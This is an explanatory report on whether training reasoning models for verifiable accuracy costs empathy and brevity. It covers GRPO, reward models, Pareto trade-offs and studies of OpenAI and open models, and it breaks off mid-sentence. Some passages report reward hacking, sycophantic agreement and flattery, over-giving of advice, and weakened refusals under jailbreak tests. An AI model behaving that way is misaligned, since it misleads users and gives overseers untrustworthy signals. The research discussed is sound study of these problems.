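# Training Reasoning Models for Accuracy Without Losing Empathy and Brevity

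## How reasoning models are trained, and what empathy and brevity mean here

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Much of that training uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether the solution to an equation matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. This has made models far better at mathematics and programming. But people also bring these models their worries and many questions that need only a two-line reply, and these checks don't measure kindness or length. Researchers disagree about whether training for accuracy makes a model colder or wordier, and about how to combine the goals of accuracy, tone and length in one model.

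Suppose a student writes to a model the night before an exam: "I've failed two tests already and I feel so stupid. I keep getting −2 and −3 for x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Can you help?" The solutions are 2 and 3, so the student has the signs wrong. A reply can be right or wrong, warm or cold, and short or long, in any of eight combinations. For example, it could wrongly confirm −2 and −3 in a long, encouraging paragraph, or it could say only "x = 2 or x = 3", which is correct and short but cold.

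### Imitation, preferences and checks

The simplest way to shape such replies is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody writes a good reply, and training raises the probability that the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the objective as imitating a fixed demonstration. The model learns the tone of the demonstrations along with their content, and developers can use this on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations, had the model's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the aim of keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result.

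In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and needs no example answers to copy. A scorer rates the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For qualities that no program can check, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second model that developers train to score new answers by showing it pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other. When the preferences come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

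A reward model can in principle favour the kind reply to the student, since people tend to prefer it. It can also learn unintended preferences, such as favouring long answers. To try to prevent a preference for length, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on 66,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths. Another language model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek still did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks, because it had seen models in long training runs learn to score well without answering better, a problem known as reward hacking.

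A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the training objective of RLHF, but an answer earns a fixed reward if a function verifies it as correct and zero otherwise. For the student's equation, the function compares the model's final answer with 2 and 3. DeepSeek asked for mathematical answers in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find them. It checked code by running it against test cases. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why verifiable rewards appealed to its developers. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise could have obscured the signal.

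*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the usual form of RLVR, in which the model writes a reasoning trace and then a response, and the reward depends only on whether the response is correct. A checker can also select examples for the model to imitate. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, discards the ones the checker marks wrong, and fine-tunes on the rest. "Verifiable" is also now used somewhat more loosely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) applies RLVR to health questions by giving each prompt a weighted list of criteria and having a language model decide which of them an answer meets. A developer could add "acknowledges the student's distress" to such a list, but the check would then depend on judgement again, even with explicit criteria.

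### One training step

Most RLVR runs through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step starts by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and scoring each one. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each answer, the number that tells the training step how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

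If the model gives the student two answers, a wrong one that scores 0 and a right one that scores 1, the mean score is 0.5. The sample standard deviation is the square root of (0.25 + 0.25) / (2 − 1), or about 0.71. Dividing each score's difference from the mean, −0.5 or +0.5, by this standard deviation gives advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71. (Some software divides by 2 instead of 2 − 1 inside the square root, which gives −1 and +1, but the difference isn't important.) Training then lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answer and raises it for those in the right one, with a limit on how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing these probabilities.

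Real groups are larger. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that skipped SFT altogether, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Four answers are enough to show what happens to tone:

| Reply to the student | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, correct, short | 1 | +0.5 |
| Curt, correct, short | 1 | +0.5 |
| Neutral, correct, three pages long | 1 | +0.5 |
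| Kind, confirms −2 and −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The three correct replies get the same reinforcement, though one is kind, one is curt and one is three pages long. If all four replies had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the reward on this prompt, however much the replies differed in tone or length.

Training can still change tone, because the advantage applies to a whole answer, including its reasoning trace and any words of comfort. In the group above, the two kind replies receive +0.5 and −1.5 while the curt one receives +0.5, so the step discourages kindness on balance, but only because a kind reply happened to be the wrong one. Another draw could have the opposite effect. Over many thousands of prompts, the effect on tone depends on whether curt answers are right more often than kind ones, which can't be determined from the formula.

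*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers agree. If one answer in sixteen is right, that answer gets an advantage of +3.75. Some researchers therefore leave the division out, although this weakens the signal from questions that the model almost never solves.

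Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. DeepSeek's version takes the probability that the reference model gives an answer, divides it by the probability that the model in training gives it, and calls for a penalty of

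ratio − log(ratio) − 1

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. A coefficient then scales the penalty. If the model in training has become half as likely as the reference to write some answer, the ratio is 2 and the penalty is about 0.31. DeepSeek's coefficient for R1-Zero was 0.001, which brings it down to 0.0003, next to advantages of around 1.

When correctness is the only reward, this penalty is the one term that pulls the model's wording towards the reference model's. It often constrains the model loosely. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so small changes could add up, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports training with no effective KL penalty. The penalty also can't preserve a style that the reference model never had, and R1-Zero started from a base model that had not been through SFT.

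### Adding goals together

The obvious remedy is to reward kindness and brevity too. Developers mostly do this with a weighted sum (also called scalarisation), in which they multiply each reward by a chosen weight and add the results (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …). Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2, and a reward model rates the kind replies 0.9 for warmth and the curt one 0.1. The kind correct reply now scores 0.98, the curt correct reply 0.82 and the kind wrong reply 0.18. Most people would want that order, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that plain GRPO can turn quite different combinations of rewards into identical advantages.

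Choosing weights means choosing among trade-offs, and the Pareto front is the standard way to describe those. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, define it as the set of trade-offs from which no objective can improve without sacrificing another. Suppose a developer has trained four models, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Warmth | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
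|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90 | 40 | 65 | 85 |
| Balanced | 80 | 70 | 75 | 79 |
| Gentle | 60 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Muddled | 75 | 60 | 67.5 | 73.5 |

Muddled is not on the front, because Balanced beats it on both goals. The other three are, because moving from any of them to another gains on one goal and loses on the other. Balanced has the highest weighted sum when the weights are equal, and Exact does when accuracy is weighted heavily. As long as every weight is positive, the model with the highest sum lies on the front, since a model that beat it on one goal without losing on the other would have a higher sum. But a model can be on the front without having the highest sum under any weights. For example, a fifth model with 85 for accuracy and 50 for warmth would be on the front, even though either Exact or Balanced would have a higher sum for every pair of weights.

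The front also helps distinguish two kinds of loss, which matters a great deal when a reasoning model turns out cold. A developer who moves from Balanced to Exact has traded warmth for accuracy. Muddled is a worse model, and better training could raise both of its scores at once.

### Empathy and its neighbours

Empathy here means how well the text of an answer recognises and responds to the user's feelings and needs. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question, and even people's feelings of empathy can differ from how they express them. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model playing someone in trouble. Their self-reported trait empathy was unrelated to their skill in expressing it. The study credited replies for encouraging the other person to say more,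 validating emotions and showing understanding, and faulted them for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to the person replying.

Warmth is friendly and caring wording. Ibrahim and colleagues define it by its effect, as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Plenty of warm text shows little empathy. For example, "You've got this, superstar!" is warm but would suit any student with any problem. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, treat empathy as dependent on context and more than surface warmth. The scoring instructions in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) also allow for the opposite case, a reply that sounds cold but helps someone steady their feelings.

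Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement (here, confirming −2 and −3) from sycophantic praise, such as telling the student that the attempt reveals a gift for algebra. It analyses these behaviours only where the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, because otherwise the error may come from ignorance. Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a reply is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same supportive phrases occur in honest and sycophantic replies. For example, "I can see how hard you've worked on this" could introduce either a correction or a false confirmation.

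For that reason, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *FIGS*. Their example is a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by peers for saying so. A good reply says firmly that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. A reply that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation avoids sycophancy but falls into what they call the "paternalism trap". The bare answer "x = 2 or x = 3" ignores the student's feelings in much the same way.

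Advice restraint means holding back solutions when the user wants to be heard. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores it separately from matching the user's emotional tone and naming the user's feelings accurately, so a model can do well on those two and still offer solutions too soon. The student asked for help, so solving the equation shows no lack of restraint. Adding an unrequested revision timetable probably would. If the message had ended at "I feel so stupid", even a correct worked solution might have been the wrong response.

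### Two kinds of length

Brevity is the absence of needless length, and a reasoning model can run long in both its reasoning trace and the final answer the user reads. DeepSeek's template has the model separate the two with tags, and its helpfulness reward model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per response and later doubled that limit, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. A long trace uses computing power and keeps the user waiting, even if the answer is only two lines. Because a short trace can also precede a rambling answer, a single figure for "response length" doesn't show which of the two is long.

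Brevity rules out only needless words, so adding a sentence about the student's bad evening arguably makes the answer no less brief, because the sentence serves a purpose. Friendly replies can also be short. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained averaged 734 characters per reply, compared with 877 for the original models.

### Three views

Some researchers think that training for accuracy worsens tone and readability because the reward covers nothing else. Others blame the training data and the other rewards used alongside it. Huang and colleagues lean toward this second view because they found no consistent loss of restraint in giving advice when they switched reasoning on in 11 models. Ibrahim and colleagues see the reverse effect, in which training for warmth reduces accuracy. Shi and colleagues reply that the damage comes mainly from fine-tuning on data unlike the test tasks.

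## The case that training for accuracy costs tone and readability

In January 2026, OpenAI lent support to the view that training for accuracy worsens a model's writing. At a developer town hall, its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and its limited capacity meant that it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. Altman still defended the decision and said that later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5.

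OpenAI's publicity had shifted in the same direction. It promoted GPT-4.5 for natural conversation and help with writing, but for GPT-5.2 it emphasised spreadsheets, presentations and code, and mentioned writing only briefly.

The question to Altman was about readability, not empathy, but some people also complained about tone. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who noticed a "flatter tone" and worse translation, though this is one reviewer's impression.

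### Whether the repair came

OpenAI released a first fix, an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, on 10 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) lists a more measured tone and how-to answers that put the most important information first. Altman called it "not a huge change". Instant answers without writing out its reasoning, so a reasoning trace can't have directly caused its problems with tone.

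GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March. OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the update focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, where problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". Some of its criticisms of the previous model don't fit the picture of a cold reasoner. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, which seems more like misplaced warmth. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint about a lengthy preamble on what the model couldn't help with. The preamble explained safety limits, so accuracy training probably didn't cause it.

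OpenAI reported that both writing and accuracy improved in GPT-5.3 Instant. It described the model as more concise and better at creative writing. In its tests, the model made up facts about 27% less often when it searched the web and 20% less often when it relied on what it had learned in training. But OpenAI was comparing the model with GPT-5.2 Instant, and Altman had promised to beat GPT-4.5.

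In October, OpenAI tried to make answers more readable by changing their format. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how ChatGPT can now replace some text with charts, buttons and forms. For example, a user who asks how to put together a seven-speed bicycle gets clickable pictures of the main parts. This could make an answer much easier to follow even if the model's prose hasn't improved.

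GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes them for professional work and promises better results with fewer output tokens. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that ask it to "be concise", presumably because that instruction could now make answers too terse.

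Shorter text can still be hard to read. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes from the last few days before launch, but acknowledged that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman saying similarly that OpenAI had more to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases.

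OpenAI has only partly fixed the problem. It reports shorter answers and a better tone, but ten months after the town hall, users again found its newest model hard to read, and Altman again promised improvements in a later one.

### Neglect, interference and displaced effort

Training for accuracy could harm tone through neglect, interference or displaced effort. These mechanisms can operate together, but each leads to different predictions and needs a different remedy.

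Training that rewards only correctness neglects other qualities, such as kindness, and leaves them free to drift. If earlier training has already given the model a good tone, most changes will make it worse, just as most random turns of the pegs put a tuned guitar out of tune.

The KL penalty for straying from the reference model offers only limited protection. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that developers compute it on the current training task, so it can't guarantee that the model keeps its broader abilities. During training on mathematics problems, for example, the penalty compares the model's answers to those problems with the reference model's. It only indirectly limits changes in how the model replies to someone who has just lost a job, through the parameters that both kinds of reply share.

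If tone worsens because it is neglected in training, the size of the decline should vary between training runs, and some runs might even improve tone. A modest reward for tone should then prevent most of the decline with little loss of accuracy. Mowshowitz's impression of Astra would fit this explanation. He finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

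Interference means that the updates that improve accuracy themselves damage tone, because both depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and an update on a mathematics problem raised the first by 1 and the second by 2. If each unit of the first improves tone by 3 points and each unit of the second worsens it by 2, the change in tone is

3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1

and the model gets slightly colder as it gets better at mathematics. With other numbers the update could just as well have made it warmer. A real model has billions of parameters, but the sum works the same way for small updates.

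When the sum is reliably negative, interference should cause a similar loss in each training run. Rewarding tone would help, but the two rewards would then push some parameters in opposite directions, so the developer would have to give up some accuracy to recover the tone. That would make the trade-off harder to avoid under interference than under the other mechanisms.

Displaced effort happens outside the model, when a developer puts staff, data and computing power into reasoning and has less left for work on tone. Altman's account fits this explanation because it concerns what OpenAI worked on and doesn't suggest that learning to code damaged the model's prose. If displaced effort is the only cause, a new release could write worse than an older one, but testing one model just before and just after accuracy training would show no loss. More work on tone should also repair the writing without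 lowering accuracy, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-5.3 Instant. That release is weak evidence against severe interference, because OpenAI may have changed many things between the earlier model and this one.

The strongest argument for this view is that correctness is easier to score than kindness, so a developer under competitive pressure will tend to focus on correctness. Tone then suffers because it gets less attention both before and during training. This can happen even if training on mathematics doesn't itself make a model cold, and if it does, the damage is greater. The developer can fix the tone afterwards, but the next push for accuracy puts it at risk again. OpenAI's year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 fits this pattern somewhat, although one company's releases can't show how common it is.

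### What learning to reason cost other abilities

Few studies have directly tested a model's empathy before and after accuracy training. A controlled test would score a model's replies to people in distress, train it only on problems with checkable answers, and score its replies again. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed less restraint in giving advice than GPT-4.1, but the two models differ in much more than their accuracy training. Researchers have measured losses in other abilities more carefully. Those losses bear on tone by analogy, since a model that loses one unrewarded skill could lose another.

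*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compares four reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Developers made the reasoning models by distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces from a stronger one. The study covers "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", but its helpfulness tests concern knowledge, language tasks and following instructions.

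The table gives scores before and after distillation. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, and IFEval checks whether a reply obeys every explicit instruction in the prompt. On MT-Bench, the model GPT-4o grades conversations from 1 to 10. StrongReject measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

| Reasoning model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 54.4 → 39.0 | 67.8 → 34.2 | 7.94 → 7.33 | 95.2 → 37.3 |
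| OpenThinker-32B | 67.1 → 58.1 | 77.3 → 54.2 | 8.32 → 8.16 | 95.0 → 46.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 67.1 → 43.8 | 77.3 → 37.3 | 8.32 → 7.98 | 95.0 → 49.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.5 → 71.6 | 89.8 → 76.9 | 8.11 → 8.03 | 95.6 → 89.2 |

All four models also did worse on LiveBench, a mixture of language, data and instruction tasks. On WildJailbreak, which tests models with prompts designed to trick them into giving harmful answers, two refused more often than before and two less often. The version Zhao and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 describes its models as ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the figures for the 70-billion-parameter model come from the 2025 version.

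None of these benchmarks measures tone. MT-Bench comes closest because its grader judges whole conversational replies, and the largest drop on it was only 0.61 points out of 10. The big losses were in following exact instructions and refusing harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues attribute failures to follow instructions to reasoning that focuses on the content of a request and neglects its format. In one case, the user had specified how the reply should end. R1-Distill-Llama-70B worked out five suitable steps but added an extra "the" to the last sentence. That error is trivial, but a model that fails to follow such instructions could also neglect "keep it to two lines" or "I just want to vent", and so write too much or give unwanted advice.

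The study is weaker evidence about accuracy rewards than its headline suggests, because all four models learned by imitating traces. Zhao and colleagues also tested two models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but had no earlier checkpoints to compare them with. QwQ-32B scored 75.6 on IFEval, 8.51 on MT-Bench and 95.0 on StrongReject, close to or above the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size from which two of the distilled models were built. The comparison is rough, since the two models' training may have differed in many ways, but it shows that a strong reasoning model can avoid losses as large as those in the table.

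### Recovering abilities by changing the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models could recover if they reasoned less. In Zero-Thinking mode, they put the end-of-reasoning marker right after the user's request, so the model had to answer at once. In Less-Thinking mode, they cut the reasoning trace off partway. In Summary-Thinking mode, GPT-4o condensed the model's trace, and the model answered from the summary.

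Refusals recovered well when the models answered without a reasoning trace. OpenThinker-32B's StrongReject score rose from 46.0 to 88.5, close to the original 95.0, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B went from resisting 28% of WildJailbreak attacks to 89%. But R1-Distill-Llama-70B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 71.6 to 41.2, so it would be a poor choice to use Zero-Thinking for every task.

Summaries helped some models a great deal. The MMLU-Pro score of s1.1-32B rose from 43.8 to 69.6, slightly above that of the original chat model, and its IFEval score rose from 37.3 to 54.2. QwQ-32B made smaller gains on both tests. OpenThinker-32B, however, fell from 54.2 to 47.9 on IFEval and from 45.5 to 28.2 on LiveBench. Because GPT-4o is itself a capable model, some of the gains may have come from its summaries being clearer or more accurate than the traces. The best cut-off point for Less-Thinking varied by task,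 so the researchers recommend adapting the amount of reasoning to the task.

These results help show whether a problem comes from the trace or from lasting changes made by training. If a model recovers an ability as soon as it stops writing a trace, training didn't erase that ability, and the trace was interfering with it. Refusals largely fit this pattern, but instruction following doesn't, since s1.1-32B scored 42.3 on IFEval without a trace, against 77.3 for the chat model it came from. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the model itself, although a model that has learned to reason first may also do badly because skipping the trace is unfamiliar.

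These benchmarks don't show whether tone behaves like refusals or like instruction following. If it behaves like refusals, a developer could restore the old tone by switching off reasoning when a user is upset, but if it behaves like instruction following, the developer would have to change the training.

### Forgetting under verifiable rewards

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* comes closer to testing accuracy rewards, though in models that work with images as well as text. Phan and colleagues first compared existing reasoning models with the models they came from. The reasoning versions were generally worse at perception tasks and at handling distorted images. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception. Its performance stayed close to that of its original model, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its developers rewarding several abilities at once.

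They then ran their own experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One version trained only on reasoning problems, with no KL penalty. Others also practised general abilities during the same training, a method known as replay. The table shows segmentation (picking out the part of an image that a description refers to), as measured by the LISA benchmark, and two reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | LISA | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
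|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the model's segmentation score by 7.6 points and its score on a text-recognition benchmark by about one point. Its scores improved on the other seven of the nine benchmarks, including VizWiz, which consists of questions about photographs taken by blind people. The case that reasoning training causes general forgetting therefore rests largely on one large drop.

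Replay with equal weights restored segmentation but gave up some of the progress in reasoning. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reasoning scores further without improving segmentation. RECAP, the remedy that Phan and colleagues propose, combines replay with weights that change during training. For each goal, it compares the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) over two successive stretches of training:

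priority = earlier average / recent average + spread of the loss / sum of the two averages

RECAP gives a goal higher priority while its loss is still falling or fluctuating, and lower priority once the loss has settled. It then divides each priority by a temperature of 5, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that the weights average 1.

Suppose the model has mastered the answer format, so its loss is flat and steady and its priority is 1 + 0 = 1. Accuracy has also stopped improving on average but still fluctuates, so its priority is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. With only these two goals, the weights are about 0.97 for format and 1.03 for accuracy. This adjustment is small, but it was the only difference between RECAP and equal-weight replay, and RECAP scored higher on all three benchmarks in the table.

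RECAP also beat reasoning-only training on all three. The reasoning-only model was therefore not on the Pareto front, and it didn't have to lose segmentation ability to reason better. The ability came back when training included it, so neglect explains the loss better than unavoidable interference does. It is uncertain whether tone would come back as easily, because a program can check segmentation against a correct answer, whereas a reward for empathy would depend on a less reliable judge.

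In the same experiment, the RECAP model's traces on reasoning problems averaged about 27 words, compared with about 67 for the reasoning-only model, with no loss of accuracy. Phan and colleagues saw an even sharper change in segmentation when they also rewarded the model for using a thinking format there. Its responses shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer as it learned to do the task without long reasoning. Traces can thus be long or short under accuracy rewards, depending on the tasks and the other rewards used.

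## The case that the losses come from the training recipe, not from accuracy

In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the ability that had declined during reasoning training recovered once training included it. Researchers who blame the training recipe, meaning the data and the rewards other than accuracy, expect tone to recover in the same way. If they are right, some models should become more accurate and more considerate at once, and changing the data or the other rewards should affect tone more than adding accuracy training does.

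### A large fall in one behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. GPT-5.5 played a person in difficulty, and each model held three-turn conversations with it about subjects such as grief, loneliness and trauma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every conversation twice, from 1 to 10, on nine dimensions.

Advice restraint had the lowest average of the nine among the leading models, at 8.28, compared with 9.60 for handling safety appropriately. Still, it usually held steady or improved from one version of a model to the next. Across 26 such version changes, it fell by more than a point only once, and the next largest fall was 0.47.

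The exception was the step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, where advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). This fall is easy to miss in the average of all nine dimensions, which dropped by only 0.32. Advice restraint accounts for most of that drop, because its fall alone lowers the average by 2.44 / 9 = 0.27.

GPT-5 became colder in only some respects. It got better at recalling what the person had said earlier (+0.56) and at making its validation specific to them (+0.23). But it offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, according to a separate count based on the wording of replies.

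The size of the fall depends somewhat on which model simulates the user. Huang and colleagues used models from three different families, and the fall ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points.

This episode can support either view. GPT-4.1 answers without a reasoning trace and GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the one large drop coincided with a move to reasoning. But GPT-5.4, a later reasoning model, regained 1.71 points and ended 0.65 below GPT-4.1 in a recalculation on matched conversations. OpenAI therefore recovered most of the lost restraint in a model that was also better at reasoning, which would be hard to explain if accuracy training always reduced restraint.

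### What an instruction brought back

Huang and colleagues then reran 30 scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only if asked. GPT-5's advice restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points, and the interval around that gain included zero.

Two other judges, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, scored GPT-5's gain at 1.67 and 1.50, which average about 46% of Claude's figure. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude's unusually low scores for GPT-5's ordinary replies. But the original comparison with GPT-4.1 also relied on those scores, so the fall of 2.44 may be too large as well. If it shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 1.1 points.

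The researchers conclude that training had suppressed the model's ability to listen but had not destroyed it. This is reasonable, and it means that a developer can repair much of the damage by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions. Developers can't leave the repair to users, because someone in distress is unlikely to begin by telling the model how to listen. The conclusion doesn't identify the cause, however, because accuracy training could suppress a habit as well as any other training.

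The judges' scores also match people's judgements only weakly. On 64 real support conversations, the scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Many ratings were tied, and Kendall's tau, which allows for ties, was only 0.15. Ignoring the ties, this means the judges and the participants put about 57 in 100 pairs of conversations in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. GPT-5 probably did give more advice, since the word-based count also indicates this, but it is less certain how much people would have minded.

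### Switching reasoning on and off

Huang and colleagues had at first concluded that reasoning harms advice restraint. In three comparisons, a reasoning model scored about two points or more below a chat model from the same developer:

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference in advice restraint |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

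They retracted this conclusion because the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. For example, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are each almost a year older than the model they are paired with, and newer models tend to show more restraint anyway.

For a cleaner test, they ran 11 models with and without a reasoning trace on 24 to 27 matched scenarios. No model lost a significant amount of restraint when it reasoned. Three gained significantly: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.51. The pooled effect on restraint was +0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57. An average loss of two points is far outside that interval, so writing a trace before answering can't explain the gaps in the table.

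But the switch leaves the model's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged. The test therefore shows what reasoning does at the moment of answering, and not what training the model to reason did to it earlier. The full effect of turning a chat model into a reasoning model has two parts:

total change = (trained, reasoning on − trained, reasoning off) + (trained, reasoning off − untrained)

The on/off test measures only the first part. Suppose a chat model scores 9 for restraint. After accuracy training, it scores 7 with reasoning off and 7.2 with reasoning on. The test would show a gain of 0.2, even though training had lowered the score by 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in instruction following. One of their distilled models stayed far below the original chat model even when it answered without a reasoning trace.

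The choice of models may also have made the result milder. A developer who offers a model both with and without reasoning has a reason to train it for ordinary conversation too. Models built only to reason, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, can't switch reasoning off, so the test had to leave out the kind of model that had looked worst.

The GLM pair in the table deserves more attention than it gets in the retraction. Its two models are small, the same size, and from the same family, so it is probably the closest of the three pairs to a before-and-after comparison. It also shows the largest gap. One pair can't establish that reasoning training caused the loss, but the on/off test doesn't account for the gap.

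### Too much helpfulness

Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5's loss came from over-optimisation for helpfulness, a form of reward hacking. People comparing two replies may slightly prefer the one that offers something concrete. A reward model would learn this preference, and the language model could then learn to give everyone advice.

GRPO could amplify even a slight bias of this kind. Suppose a reward model gives 0.68 to a reply that only listens and 0.70 to the same reply with a plan attached. The mean is 0.69 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.014, so the advantages are about −0.71 and +0.71, the same as for a wrong and a right answer to the student's equation. Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO favor the plan as strongly as it favored the right answer, even though the rewards differ by only 0.02.

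If this is what happened, the reward meant to make the model pleasant to talk to caused the losses, and the accuracy reward contributed little. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and they ran no training experiment to test it. Accuracy training could also explain the behaviour. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of problems might come to treat a sad message as one more problem to solve. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to train copies of one model with each reward separately.

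Comparing model generations gives the recipe view broader support. Across 15 Qwen models from four generations, which varied about a hundredfold in size, emotional-support scores correlated more strongly with generation (0.80) than with number of parameters (0.57). Among models with roughly 27 to 32 billion parameters, the score rose 3.07 points across generations. Qwen's developers greatly expanded reasoning training over the same period, so accuracy and support improved together.

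Huang and colleagues infer that developers must improve restraint through alignment and data, because larger models don't reliably show more of it. That goes a little beyond the evidence. A new generation of models usually has new pretraining data and other changes as well as a new recipe for the later stages of training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison does show that more reasoning training needn't make a family of models worse at emotional support.

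### Do more capable models give better support?

If accuracy and empathy conflicted strongly, the most capable models would tend to give poor emotional support. In *HEART* (2026), researchers from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three American universities collected replies from people and 16 language models to 300 emotional conversations. Judges compared the replies in pairs, and the researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess.

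For 15 of the models, the researchers compared these ratings with scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.70, so more capable models generally gave better support. Without three models from Meta's Llama family, which rank low on both measures, the correlation falls to about 0.4.

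The exceptions are large:

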